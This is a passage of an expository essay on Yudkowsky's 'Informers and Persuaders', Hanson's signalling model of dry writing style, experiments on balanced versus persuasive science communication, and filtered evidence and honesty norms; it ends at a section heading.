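# Yudkowsky's "Informers and Persuaders" and the norm of communicating to inform

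## The 2009 exchange and Yudkowsky's two kinds of writer

Eliezer Yudkowsky published the short blog post "Informers and Persuaders" on 10 February 2009. In it he imagines an academic world where nobody cares about status or style, and asks how an author who wants readers to be well informed would write there, and how one who wants to win adherents for a theory would. Yudkowsky is an American writer and artificial-intelligence researcher who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His opponent in the argument, Robin Hanson, is an economist at George Mason University. Both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a blog about how people can bring their beliefs closer to reality despite biases such as overconfidence and wishful thinking. According to its *About* page, the blog began in November 2006 with a few dozen authors, but Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote most of the posts. Early in 2009 Yudkowsky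 left for a new sister site, Less Wrong.

The post is hard to follow on its own because it came late in a quarrel that started over a piece of science fiction.

### The story and the complaint

Between 30 January and 6 February 2009, Yudkowsky serialised "Three Worlds Collide", a novella in eight parts. He wrote it to illustrate points about rational conduct and metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat their own children and think this is right. The Superhappies have eliminated suffering and propose to remove it from humans as well. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity undergoes the change. In the other, the crew blows up a star to cut the route to the human worlds, killing fifteen billion people.

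An anonymous reader reported agreeing with Yudkowsky more after finishing the story, and took this as a sign of manipulation rather than rationality. The reader added that philosophy in fictional form seems to affect people strongly even when the fiction is poor, and gave Ayn Rand as the example.

Hanson (2009) had made a more careful version of the complaint in a comment of 6 February. He argued that people hold inconsistent moral beliefs and do not like to admit it, so their views shift with the dilemmas they happen to consider and the order they consider them in, especially when a good writer guides them. Hanson expected that Yudkowsky had picked his dilemmas to lead readers towards his own morality. But any author of moral fiction can do that, and readers have no particular reason to think Yudkowsky's morals are better than other authors'. For reading that might change his moral beliefs,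 Hanson preferred professional philosophers and other academics who made their arguments explicit.

Yudkowsky answered that he had set out the explicit arguments in earlier posts before he dared to publish the story, and that within the story he had put the Superhappy case in the best light he could. Hanson thought neither point should make readers less wary, because an author who has argued openly in one place can still practise what Hanson called "sneaky persuasion" in another.

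Readers' reports on this are mixed. One reader granted that the Superhappies got a fair hearing as debaters but thought the endings were rigged, because the ending in which they prevail took up one rather dull instalment, while the other took up two and had cleverer plotting and more about the characters. That is the sort of tilt Hanson had in mind, and treating the arguments carefully would not remove it. But another reader said the story had pushed them further towards the Superhappies, so if Yudkowsky was steering readers, he did not steer them all the same way.

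### Fiction as moral argument

Yudkowsky's full reply came on 9 February in *(Moral) Truth in Fiction?* He drew on a half-remembered book on reading for the idea that nonfiction is for communicating knowledge and fiction for communicating experience. His example is a scene from one of his earlier stories, in which a teacher asks a student a rapid series of questions whose right answer is always "less than a second". When the teacher then asks how long it takes to give up a cherished theory, the student gives the same answer out of habit, and the teacher shouts him down. A plain statement of the moral (do not complete a pattern just because it is there) would be much shorter. Yudkowsky doubted that any series of abstract statements could produce the same learning, because the scene gives the reader some practice at catching the mistake.

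He then made the stronger claim that Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin* was both a historically powerful argument against slavery and a valid one. In his view, human morality consists partly of the capacity to feel other people's suffering, so a book that puts readers in the place of a slave engages the faculty that should decide the question. He thought it might be the only argument that could work for some people. The claim depends on a fact outside the book, that slaves had inner experience. Yudkowsky conceded that if they had not, the novel would have deceived everyone it moved.

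A commenter who signed as Yvain rejected this, arguing that "I sympathise with someone who suffers under policy X" does not entail "policy X is wrong". Yvain imagined a novel about a girl who dies of injuries from sweatshop work. It would move readers just as much, but leave them less able to judge sweatshops, because the opposing considerations are harder to turn into a novel. After some discussion, Yvain traced the disagreement to the word "valid". In the strict sense, a valid argument has premises that establish its conclusion, and a novel has neither. In the loose sense, a valid argument is just "a good point", so "slavery increases cotton production" is a valid argument for slavery. Yvain was willing to call *Uncle Tom's Cabin* a very intense way of making a good point, but saw a danger that the intensity would swamp everything else a reader ought to weigh.

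This seems right about the logic, but it doesn't refute a good part of Yudkowsky's case. He had also argued that abstract argument is, if anything, easier to abuse than fiction. It is harder to write a believable story in which slavery benefits the slave than to write the sentence "slavery is good for the slave", because readers are more likely to notice a gap in the reasoning when they see it played out. Yvain, who argued against him, still saw some merit in the related point that a story brings readers closer to thinking about a case concretely.

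Yudkowsky criticised *Atlas Shrugged* and its imitators for giving the author's beliefs to heroes and the opposing ones to villains. He admitted that even honest fiction can bypass a reader's critical faculties, and that warning people against treating stories as evidence does not stop them from doing it. A story also has to be specific, so it cannot depict a state of uncertainty about what will happen. For that reason he had long had mixed feelings about publishing longer fiction about the future. He had fewer worries about short pieces that make a philosophical point.

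Hanson replied in the comments that this was beside his point. His question was whether typical readers could reasonably trust an author's judgement about which fictions would inform them, given how much propaganda the average author of similar-looking stories includes.

### Hanson's case against propaganda

He developed the thought in a post of his own, *Against Propaganda* (2009), which appeared before Yudkowsky's next one. Hanson begins by sorting the changes that reading can make to a person's beliefs into four kinds:

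- random changes, which correlate with little of interest;
- "info", which makes beliefs correlate more closely with the world as it is;
- persuasion, which makes beliefs correlate more closely with what the author would like readers to believe;
- other changes, which correlate with anything else of interest.

Many readers want information and are wary of persuasion, so they look for signs of how much of each a text offers. Some people want persuasion and are wary of information, and they look for signs too. Hanson's examples of this second group are people at religious and patriotic gatherings, teams listening to a coach, and the audiences of motivational speakers. The leaders who address them tend to use simple, repetitive, emotional language, with engaging stories, music and vivid pictures. Lawyers, engineers, accountants and academics often face experts who may be hostile. They use precise,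 flat language, state their methods and premises, deal with opposing views and announce their conclusions early.

Hanson thinks the difference arises because authors choose a style both to suit the setting and to influence what readers infer about them. Economists call the second motive signalling. An author who wants to look uninterested in propaganda will avoid a compelling story even where it would help readers absorb the information, because readers who cannot see that it helps may think worse of the author for using it.

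Hanson acknowledged that the sober style has impurities of its own. Professionals also want to signal expertise and status, so they add needless length, obscure wording and references to prestigious institutions. He was ready to give those up, but was much less willing to risk his reputation for using little persuasion. He therefore tended to avoid "emotion, color, flash, stories, vagueness, repetition, rambling, and even eloquence." He said this choice suited his own goals and personality, and allowed that other styles were reasonable, but he warned that writers tempted by them should wonder how sure they can be that they are not just looking for an excuse to be more persuasive.

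### A world without status

In "Informers and Persuaders", Yudkowsky takes up Hanson's list and asks what would happen to it if signalling did not exist. He imagines a universe in which academics write papers, and editors accept them, without considering the impression they make. Nobody tries to look serious or fears looking silly, and readers form no such impressions. In this world there are only two motives for writing a paper.

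A Persuader has a theory and wants to gain adherents for it. The theory may be true or false, and the Persuader may hold it for good or bad reasons. An Informer wants only to give people more unfiltered evidence and to see it added up correctly, with no attachment to any theory, including their own. The definitions concern what a writer wants, so a Persuader need not be a liar.

Yudkowsky admires the Informer, whose love of truth-finding he calls "utterly pure and virtuous", but he doesn't make it a rule that anyone should write like one. The post is a thought experiment about style, full of phrases such as "I would guess", and it offers no data on how real authors behave. When MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Informers and Persuaders* reposted it for further discussion, the included summary from the site's wiki described it as "a purely hypothetical scenario".

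The method depends on separating first-order from second-order behaviour. First-order behaviour is what a writer does when nobody judges motives from style. Second-order behaviour is what the same writer does once readers start to judge and writers respond to being judged. The distinction matters because a Persuader gains by passing for an Informer, while an Informer, as Yudkowsky defines one, does not care about appearances.

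Yudkowsky starts with formality, which he expects both types to use much less than real academics do. By his own estimate he had read about a hundred books on writing, and all of them treated formality as a kind of disorder that prose slides into when the writer stops making an effort. Long words come more easily than short ones, and abstractions more easily than concrete details. He speculates, without citing any evidence, that formality became linked with authority because people in authority could take less trouble over their writing and still make their audience read it. If he is right, formality never had much to do with keeping propaganda out.

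Technical vocabulary would remain, since both types care about precision and finer distinctions need new words. The writer would make the rest of the sentence as easy as possible. Real readers would find the mixture odd, because a sentence might open in words anyone could follow and end in a structure of concepts that only specialists understand. Physicists with secure reputations would no longer be the only people free to coin playful terms like "quark" and "Big Bang".

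A first-order Persuader would use open insults and character assassination. An Informer would never do so, but might mention that a paper came from an obscure organisation and had not yet been replicated, or that its author had retracted earlier results. The Informer must mention such facts evenhandedly, wherever they are true. Second-order Persuaders learn to limit their attacks to things an Informer might point out, which makes the two types hard to tell apart from their writing.

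Both kinds of writer may also appeal to emotion. An Informer might close a paper on asteroid strikes by remarking that the near future looks safe, but that the possible death toll justifies a programme to watch the sky. The Informer would first weigh the importance of the values at stake against the chance that the emotion would interfere with readers' judgement, or that the conclusion would later need retracting. Persuaders have a far stronger motive to stir feeling. Once readers are on their guard, Persuaders switch to dispassionate language, dwell on the facts that arouse emotion, and let readers draw the desired conclusion for themselves. Yudkowsky gives formality little credit partly because it is so easy to use as a disguise.

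In a parenthesis, Yudkowsky excludes arguments about policy or morality from his main thought experiment. Both types of writer must make value-laden claims and use emotionally charged facts in such arguments, so a reader can't use either to tell them apart. The difference is whether the writer collects facts evenhandedly or lopsidedly. This exception covers the cases that started the quarrel, since "Three Worlds Collide" and *Uncle Tom's Cabin* were both moral arguments. The test that applies to them depends on how the author gathered the material, which readers usually cannot observe.

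### The Progenitorivox passage

Yudkowsky illustrates his point about stories with a conventional report of a drug trial, which might contain the sentence "The subjects were administered Progenitorivox" (he made up the drug). A reader learns only that the subjects received the drug. Yudkowsky thinks the sentence's main effect is the dull sensation of having heard an authoritative fact.

His alternative follows a typical subject called James. Every Wednesday at two o'clock, James comes to the investigator's laboratory and, with a grimace, swallows two yellow pills from his bottle while the investigator watches. At the end of the study, he and the other students file into a classroom and fill out surveys waiting on the desks. As they leave, the investigator hands each a cheque for fifty dollars.

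A reader of this version learns how often the subjects took the pills and that someone watched them do it, which matters because people in trials often skip doses. The reader also learns that the subjects were students, that the results came from written surveys they completed in one room, and that they were paid on the way out. These details let a critic ask questions that the conventional sentence would not prompt, such as whether students sitting together influenced one another's answers, or whether the investigator who watched James knew if his pills were a placebo.

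The passage also omits the dose and the number of subjects, which any real paper would need to state somewhere. Readers have to trust that James was typical, though a Persuader could have picked the subject whose case looked best. Yudkowsky hedges about whether this is the most efficient way to convey the information, but he does think it is efficient. He guesses that scientists avoid it mainly because they would not look distant and authoritative enough.

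There is some precedent in real science for combining narrative with measurement. One reader of the post recalled Robert Millikan's 1926 account of his work on cosmic rays, which describes spending ten days in August at a snow-fed lake 11,800 feet up and sinking electroscopes as deep as 67 feet. The readings kept falling until the instruments reached a depth of 50 feet. Since the air above the lake absorbed as much radiation as another 23 feet of water, Millikan could conclude that rays from outside the atmosphere were able to pass through 73 feet of water. He also mentions the lake's beauty, which adds nothing to the calculation but doesn't interfere with it.

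### Hanson's list revisited

Yudkowsky then works through the devices that Hanson said he avoided, and guesses how each type would treat them to first order.

| Device | Persuader | Informer |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Seeks it out | Avoids it where it may bias readers; if the subject makes it unavoidable, as with slavery, points out the emotion and its likely effect and tries not to inflame it |
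| Colour | Seeks it out | May highlight the most important parts, but seldom a single piece of evidence |
| Flash | Seeks it out | Has no use for it |
| Eloquence | Seeks it out | Accepts it when the argument happens to have an elegant structure |
| Vagueness | Uses it when there is something to hide | Uses it when details are unknowable or almost certainly irrelevant |
| Repetition | Rehearses favourite arguments, but stops before it annoys | Does not rehearse evidence; may repeat details of procedure |
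| Rambling | Avoids it, because nobody wants to read it | No guess given |
| Stories | Uses them where they will persuade, and avoids them where readers might picture too much | Uses them to convey an important experience or details that fit story form; never to arouse emotion on a question of simple fact |

Hanson treated every item as something to avoid. In Yudkowsky's version, only flash is useless to an Informer. Informers and Persuaders may both use most of the other devices, but for different reasons. This helps writers examine their own motives, but it helps suspicious readers less, since a vague paragraph looks much the same whether its author is hiding a detail or never had one. Hanson complained in the comments that his claims were about real equilibrium behaviour, meaning what authors and readers do once each side has adjusted to the other, and that first-order strategies left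 most of that out. By 12 February he had put his side into a small mathematical model in *Signaling Math*. Another commenter objected to the distinction between informing and persuading, arguing that all communication persuades.

Yudkowsky ends by conceding that when an eloquent Persuader has already obscured an issue, an Informer may have reason to be deliberately eloquent in reply, but only to exactly the same degree. He gives no way to measure that degree, and the writer who must judge it is the one who wants to be eloquent. He seems to have seen the problem, because he calls the concession a "wonderful excuse" and thinks it a pity that it exists. Hanson had warned against looking for this kind of excuse.

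## Whether a plain style shows that a writer means to inform

Hanson complained that "Informers and Persuaders" ignored equilibrium behaviour, with a jibe about "some hypothetical world of clueless caricatures". He also asked why Yudkowsky gave a few writing experts more weight than the many people who teach writing in law, engineering, accounting and academia. Two days after the post, he tried to show how sceptical readers could push writers towards a dry style.

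### Hanson's model

*Signaling Math* reduces the problem to one choice, how much emotion to put into a piece of writing. Each author has a "propaganda factor" p, which measures how much they care about persuading readers relative to informing them. The author picks a level of emotion e. Readers see e but not p, although everyone knows that p cannot exceed some maximum m. The author tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

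U = −0.5(e − p)² − E[p|e]

The first term is a penalty for writing with more or less emotion than suits the author's purpose. The second, E[p|e], is the readers' estimate of p after they have seen e, and authors want it to be low. If readers already knew p, style could not change their opinion, so every author would choose e = p. A pure informer, with p = 0, would write at e = 0, which is the level of emotion that informs best. Anything below zero is too dry.

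Now suppose readers don't know p. Raising e slightly changes the first term at the rate p − e, and changes the second at whatever rate the readers' estimate climbs. At the author's best choice the two effects cancel. Hanson also assumes that readers draw the correct inference, so their estimate on seeing e is the true p of the author who chose it. Together these conditions give dp/de = p − e, which has the general solution p = e + 1 + C·exp(e), where C is a constant. The worst possible author fixes the constant. Readers will identify that author anyway, so restraint gains nothing and e = m. The result is

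p = e + 1 − exp(e − m).

With m = 3, the formula gives these values:

| Author's p | Emotion if readers knew p | Emotion the author chooses | Penalty for writing too drily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2.63 | 2.63 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 1.86 | 1.86 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.98 | 0.48 |

Readers can infer from the style what kind of author wrote it, so nobody fools them. Everyone except the worst author still writes more drily than they would like, and the pure informer loses the most, by giving up clarity. Writing at e = 0 would be worse for the informer, who would look exactly like someone with a propaganda factor of 0.95 and would lose 0.95 in reputation to avoid losing 0.48 in style.

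Hanson's pure informer cares about reputation as much as any other author does. Yudkowsky's Informer doesn't care about it at all, and so would write at zero and accept the misjudgement. Hanson seems to have the stronger argument here, because even an author without vanity has a reason to care whether readers believe what they read, if the aim is to inform them well. He summarised his view as "reader trust cannot be assumed", which is why he thought it irrelevant that an author writing for trusting readers would use much more emotion.

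More strangely, the mix of authors makes no difference in the model. Only the maximum m appears in the formula, so one extreme propagandist in a million authors would make everyone write as drily as a thousand would. One commenter on *Against Propaganda* had objected that Hanson knew far more about Yudkowsky than any one story could signal. For the same reason that the mix doesn't matter, knowing an author's track record helps in the model only if it rules out the worst cases. Even if readers were certain that an author's p was no higher than 0.5, a pure informer would still write at about −0.70.

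### If formality is an easy disguise

The model works because persuaders lose more by writing dryly than informers do. An author with p = 3 who imitated the pure informer's style would gain 3 in reputation but incur a penalty of about 7.9, compared with 0.48 for the informer. The difference comes from the (e − p)² term, which Hanson assumed rather than derived from anything about how persuasion works.

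Yudkowsky had already denied that a formal style shows a writer means to inform, calling formality an easy disguise. If a Persuader can win readers over as well in that disguise as by pleading openly, the penalty for writing formally doesn't depend on the author's propaganda factor, p. Suppose the penalty is 0.5e² for every author. Any style that improves one author's reputation then appeals equally to all the others, so no style can identify the informers. Economists call this pooling. If propaganda factors ran evenly from 0 to 3, readers would have to assume the average, 1.5, for every author. The dry style could still survive, because readers might assume the worst of anyone who abandoned it. Everyone would then write less clearly, and readers would learn nothing about authors' motives in return.

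In a middle case, the disguise is easy but still harder for persuaders than for informers. If the penalty in Hanson's formula is halved, the pure informer has to write at −1.82 instead of −0.98 and loses 0.83 instead of 0.48. The economist Bryan Caplan argues more generally in *What Happens When Signaling Gets Cheaper?* that if a signal becomes half as burdensome per unit, people need twice as much of it to stand out. So making formality easier may hurt informers well before formality stops working as a signal. Prose can presumably get only so dry, and at that limit the different kinds of author would start to write alike.

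Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with the tool tailored their letters more closely to the job posts. Afterwards the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to work histories. Tailoring a letter is not the same as leaving emotion out of a paper, but Yudkowsky's objection relies on the same mechanism, in which a signal becomes less informative once it is easy to produce. The study also suggests that when style stops helping readers, they look for a record that is harder to fake.

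Markowitz and Hancock (2016), in *Linguistic Obfuscation in Fraudulent Science*, compared 253 papers retracted for fraudulent data with 253 unretracted papers from the same journals. The fraudulent papers had more jargon and more abstract wording, were harder to read, and contained fewer positive-emotion words. They also averaged about 3.5 more references, which Markowitz and Hancock read as another way of making a paper harder to check. These findings count against treating a flat, technical manner as a sign of good faith. The differences were small, though. A statistical model that used these features sorted only 57.2% of papers correctly and wrongly flagged 46% of the unretracted ones. Fraud is also much narrower than persuasion, and nearly all biomedical papers are formal, so the comparison can't show whether a vivid style is linked to fraud.

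### What the commenters objected to

The fraud findings fit a suggestion that a commenter on *Against Propaganda* made in 2009. The commenter argued that clear writing makes a claim easier to criticise, so an author who writes clearly risks more. Listeners can therefore reasonably trust such an author more without checking everything themselves, since others could check. Hanson replied that informative authors often have little idea what conclusions readers will draw, which did not address this point.

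It is a good point, because "plain style" can mean either dry prose, which has little emotion in it, or clear prose, which lets the reader see where the argument could fail. A persuader with a weak case can easily be dry but has a lot to lose by being clear, whereas an informer loses nothing by it. Clarity would therefore put persuaders at the disadvantage that Hanson's model requires, without forcing informers to write badly.

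Other readers criticized the model itself. One asked how anybody could measure e or p in practice, and what justified reducing such complicated things to two numbers. This reader said that until someone did the study, the model was a hypothesis that lent no particular support to any conclusion. Hanson answered that it would not be much harder to test than most signalling hypotheses in social science, but he saw no point in explaining how. A second critic objected to Hanson using the model to advise Yudkowsky, when readers already have a highly evolved social intelligence for judging people, and asked for a version with noise and repeated encounters. Hanson replied that every model leaves out relevant details and that the critic's intuition merely disagreed with his.

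A third commenter noted that equations can themselves signal rigour, so writers will use more of them than they would like. Hanson agreed that writers must use mathematics excessively to signal competence credibly.

The critics were right that a consistent model is not evidence. *Signaling Math* shows that a dry style could reveal a writer's motives if the costs were as Hanson assumed, but it can't show that his assumption is true.

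König and Jucks (2019) came close to testing one part of Yudkowsky's idea in *Influence of Enthusiastic Language on the Credibility of Health Information*. They showed 270 German students a forum post explaining a brain-scanning technique. The facts were the same for everyone, but half the students read a version with added remarks such as "I think the topic is fascinating!" Contrary to what König and Jucks had predicted, students rated the enthusiastic author as more manipulative than the neutral one (3.85 against 2.70 on a seven-point scale) and his information as less credible (4.48 against 5.11).

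They also varied whether the author introduced himself as a university scientist or an industry lobbyist. Enthusiasm made the scientist seem less honest and less well-meaning but did not change either rating for the lobbyist, perhaps because people expect lobbyists to be promoting something. The participants were young and mostly female, and the enthusiastic answer followed a neutrally worded question, which may have made it seem out of place. Still, these readers did what Hanson said readers do. The experiment could not test whether they judged the author's motives correctly, because there was no real author.

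### Informing and persuading in science

The arguments so far concern tone, but Alexandra Freeman, in *Should scientific papers inform or persuade?*, draws the distinction by the communicator's aim. Freeman made science documentaries before directing the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at the University of Cambridge, whose motto is "to inform and not persuade". In her account, communicators who inform offer balanced evidence and succeed if the audience understands it. Those who persuade want the audience to believe the evidence. They offer a take-home message and succeed if attitudes or behaviour change. A doctor seeking a patient's consent should inform, a marketing department persuades, and most work lies somewhere in between.

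Freeman argues that academic papers have drifted towards persuasion because journals reward it. In their guides for authors, journals ask for a focused message and a streamlined narrative, which leaves little room for limitations and inconvenient results. She proposes that journals publish short, readable stories, while researchers put full methods, data and failures in a separate public record, which others would use to assess their work. She launched a platform for this, Octopus, in 2022. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted the story fragment inside the paper, where it would carry details of the method. Freeman wants to change what researchers gain by each kind of writing, rather than have readers detect motives from prose.

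Freeman also holds that being maximally informative and being maximally persuasive undermine each other. That is too strong if it means that persuaders must use few facts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far it shifted people's attitudes, for both human and AI persuaders. When the researchers restricted how much the AI could convey, its advantage over the humans disappeared. So a text full of facts may come from a very good persuader. The conflict she describes is over uncertainties and facts that count against their position, which persuaders would prefer to leave out.

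### Experiments on balanced messages

In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), several of them from the Winton Centre, compared official texts written to persuade with their own rewritten versions. The rewrites followed five rules: inform rather than persuade, give benefits and harms without false balance, disclose uncertainty, state the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance. Each participant read one version without being told who had produced it.

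The first experiment, in April 2021, used 2,928 British adults under 50 who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine. The persuasive text came from the National Health Service website and called the vaccines "safe and effective". The balanced text gave trial results and the frequency of side effects. A third group read a lightly edited version. Readers trusted the information about equally, at 5.28 out of 7 for the persuasive text and 5.39 for the balanced one, and their intention to get vaccinated did not differ.

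In the second experiment, Kerr and colleagues asked 1,034 adults about building a new nuclear power plant. This time the balanced text earned slightly more trust, 4.92 against 4.70, and so did its unnamed producers. But readers of the persuasive text supported the plant more. Kerr and colleagues had not measured support beforehand, so they could not tell whether the persuasive text had raised it or the balanced text had lowered it.

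That gap hardly matters for Hanson's question. Either way, a communicator who wanted the plant built would have done worse with the balanced text, while one who only wanted people to understand the issue would not have minded using it. Balance therefore put persuaders at a greater disadvantage than informers, which dryness may not do. The vaccine experiment found no such disadvantage, so this doesn't always hold. The persuasive texts were also ordinary government prose, not the most persuasive possible, and both argued in favour of something.

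Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) found the same tension in a larger study, *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, with experiments on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance either, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. A persuader would therefore have had little reason to be vague, but would still have had a motive to hide the drawbacks.

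It is less clear that readers reward balance because they take it as a sign of honest motives. In both of Kerr and colleagues' experiments, the extra trust came from people who began neutral or hostile to the message. Among the keenest supporters of vaccination, about 14% of that sample, the persuasive text did slightly better. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, with 601 Americans reading about vaccine side effects and 1,001 about hurricanes. They gave different people opposite findings, for instance that hurricanes had or had not become more frequent since 1900, and admitted uncertainty to only some of them. The admission raised trust among readers whose beliefs the finding contradicted and lowered it among readers who already agreed.

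If readers were inferring the author's motives in the way Hanson describes, the same admission should have moved everyone's trust in the same direction. Instead, these readers seem to have liked whatever left more room for their own opinion. An admission could also sway readers while lowering their trust. People who believed that extreme weather had increased trusted the report of more hurricanes less when it admitted uncertainty, but they still became less inclined to believe its conclusion.

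The pattern may not hold everywhere. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a field test on the BBC News website, and found that prior beliefs did not affect how people responded to uncertainty. Dries and colleagues suggest that those messages may not have been controversial enough. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* is less encouraging for transparency. It asked 763 vaccine-hesitant people to pick the most trustworthy of four formats. The format that gave both benefits and harms as absolute risks drew 28.3% of them, while 29.0% chose one that gave only the benefit, as a relative risk, which usually makes an effect look bigger. A health service would most want to reassure these readers by being open, yet many of them could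 not tell, or did not mind, that the harms were missing.

Most of these experiments measured reactions to a single message, and Hanson's model covers only that case. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, a randomised trial on vaccine announcements, supports the critic who asked for repeated encounters. One announcement gave a single figure for effectiveness, and another gave a range and explained why the figure was uncertain. The confident version could have benefits at first, but unwarranted certainty could do damage later, when people met conflicting information.

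## Selective evidence, honesty and the objection that all speech persuades

A writer can mislead readers by choosing what to leave out, even if every statement is true. Yudkowsky examined this problem in 2007, more than a year before "Informers and Persuaders", in two posts about what an argument is worth when its author has picked the conclusion in advance.

### The arguer who writes the conclusion first

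In *The Bottom Line* (2007), Yudkowsky describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Buyers can guess which one from signs such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers to speak for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with the signs that favour B and leaves out those that favour A. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs of both boxes before writing down a probability.

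Although the two sheets may end in similar words, the inquirer would have written a different last line if the signs had been different, while the arguer's depends only on who paid. Checking that each sign is real doesn't reveal this difference, because the arguer never lies about the signs.

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) considers a buyer who can't inspect the boxes and has only the arguer's word. Each true statement is evidence, so it seems that the buyer has to take it into account and that an arguer with enough signs to choose from could make the buyer believe anything. Yudkowsky answers that the buyer has learned both that box B has a blue stamp and that this particular arguer chose to mention it. LessWrong's topic page on *Filtered Evidence* defines it as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis.

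A coin example shows how much the selection can matter. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it lands heads three-quarters of the time. Someone flips it eight times and reports three flips that came up heads. A head is 1.5 times as likely from the biased coin (0.75 against 0.5), so three heads multiply the odds by 1.5³. A listener who takes the report at face value reaches odds of 3.375 to 1 that the coin is biased, a probability of 77%.

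If the listener knows that the speaker reports every head and no tails, they can infer that the other five flips were tails. A tail is half as likely from the biased coin as from a fair one (0.25 against 0.5), so the odds become 1.5³ × 0.5⁵, or about 0.105 to 1, which puts the chance of bias under 10%. A listener who considered only the reported heads would conclude that the coin was probably biased, even though every statement they heard was true.

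Other ways of choosing give other answers:

| How the speaker chose what to report | Odds for bias | Probability of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Picked three flips in advance and would have reported tails too | 3.375 to 1 | 77% |
| Picked any three heads, however many there were | 1.16 to 1 | 54% |
| Reported every head and no tails | 0.105 to 1 | 9.5% |

The middle case is close to even because eight flips usually include at least three heads with either coin, 86% of the time if it is fair and 99.6% if it is biased. More flips can mislead a trusting listener more. Twenty flips of a fair coin typically include ten heads, and a listener who heard about only those and took them at face value would give odds of about 58 to 1 that the coin was biased.

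Yudkowsky makes the same point with the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host opens another to reveal an empty room. The contestant sees the same thing whatever rule the host follows, but the rule determines whether switching to the remaining door helps. If the host always opens a door to an empty room, the contestant should switch. If the host always opens door two, whatever is behind it, switching makes no difference. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the one with the money, switching loses.

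Outside puzzles, readers seldom know how an author chose which evidence to present. One reader of *The Bottom Line* asked what could show whether an author had written the conclusion first, and said that newspapers and journals do little to help. Another suggested three tests, none of which depends on writing style: the author's record of accuracy, the lack of any incentive for bias, and spot checks of what the author had left out.

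Yudkowsky warned readers against dismissing any argument they dislike as filtered. People who know a dispute well have usually heard their own side's best points already, so an opponent's one-sided case gives them no reason to imagine further evidence in their favour. Missing evidence is mainly a concern for someone hearing one side of an argument for the first time. dkl9 (2023) adds in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* that it is often hard to make a convincing case for something false, so a convincing case is at least a little evidence for its conclusion.

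### Not lying and informing

People who adopt the norm of communicating to inform try to give listeners what they need to judge for themselves, rather than steer them to a chosen conclusion. The coin example shows that this requires more than avoiding lies.

Yudkowsky's own long-standing habit was closer to not lying. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018), he calls this the wizard's code, after the wizards in Ursula Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*, who may withhold the truth but never say anything false. He had not recommended it to others, partly because it is much easier for people who are quick with words. He also thought the code was incomplete, since he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews in his attic.

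Yudkowsky's alternative is that people should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person and should never lie about when they would lie. If he had hidden a fugitive the night before, he might lie to a friend who asked what he had done. But if the friend asked whether he would lie to protect a fugitive, he would have to describe his policy honestly or openly decline to answer.

This could help the listener in the coin example, who needs to know the speaker's rule more than the result of another flip. Yudkowsky's short version of the code covers misleading people as well as lying to them, so a listener could ask, "Would you leave out the tails?" However, the listener has to think to ask, and an informer would have mentioned the tails without being asked. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, valued the idea but doubted that a community could yet use it as a shared rule. Pace needed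 several readings to understand the post and at first took it to mean that people may lie if they are open about it, which Yudkowsky had denied in capital letters.

Zack M. Davis, who writes about reasoning and honesty on LessWrong, thought this attention to lies was misplaced. In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (2019), he borrows a scene from *Atlas Shrugged* in which a government science institute wants to discredit a new alloy. The institute announces that a fissure "may" appear after heavy use, and that nobody can entirely rule out an unknown molecular reaction. Davis imagines the young scientist who drafted the announcement. Tests had shown that the alloy was better than steel in every way, but the scientist's boss expected a damning report. The scientist checks whether each sentence is literally true and finds that they all are.

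Davis argues that people who want to deceive but have sworn not to lie will drift towards whatever kind of deception the oath still allows. He offers this as a hypothesis about psychology, and his example is fictional. Still, the scientist's method would work for the same reason that reporting only heads works. Davis notes that a reader who knew the institute's motives could draw the opposite conclusion, that the alloy must be excellent if this was the worst the institute could find. But most of the public would trust the institute and never make that correction.

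Informing people doesn't require telling them everything. One contributor to *The Onion Test for Integrity* describes keeping some matters private while telling people what kinds of matters those are, so that the silence misleads nobody. A speaker who said "I'm only going to tell you about the heads" would meet this standard, as would a doctor who declined to discuss another patient.

The norm of informing is easy to confuse with a broader heuristic, that people should not give information they expect to move the listener's beliefs in the wrong direction. Yudkowsky first called his proposal the "Bayesian code of honesty", because listeners who knew what he would lie about would never get evidence from him that pointed the wrong way, and readers broadened that idea into the heuristic in the discussion that followed. *On Lies and Liars* raises the problem of whose expectations should count.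 They can't be the listeners', because listeners would correct for any error they could foresee, and they can't be those of someone who knows the full truth, because nobody does. The natural answer is that speakers should go by what they know at the time, but they may then withhold true and relevant information, as a 2019 dispute about AI shows.

### If every message changes a mind

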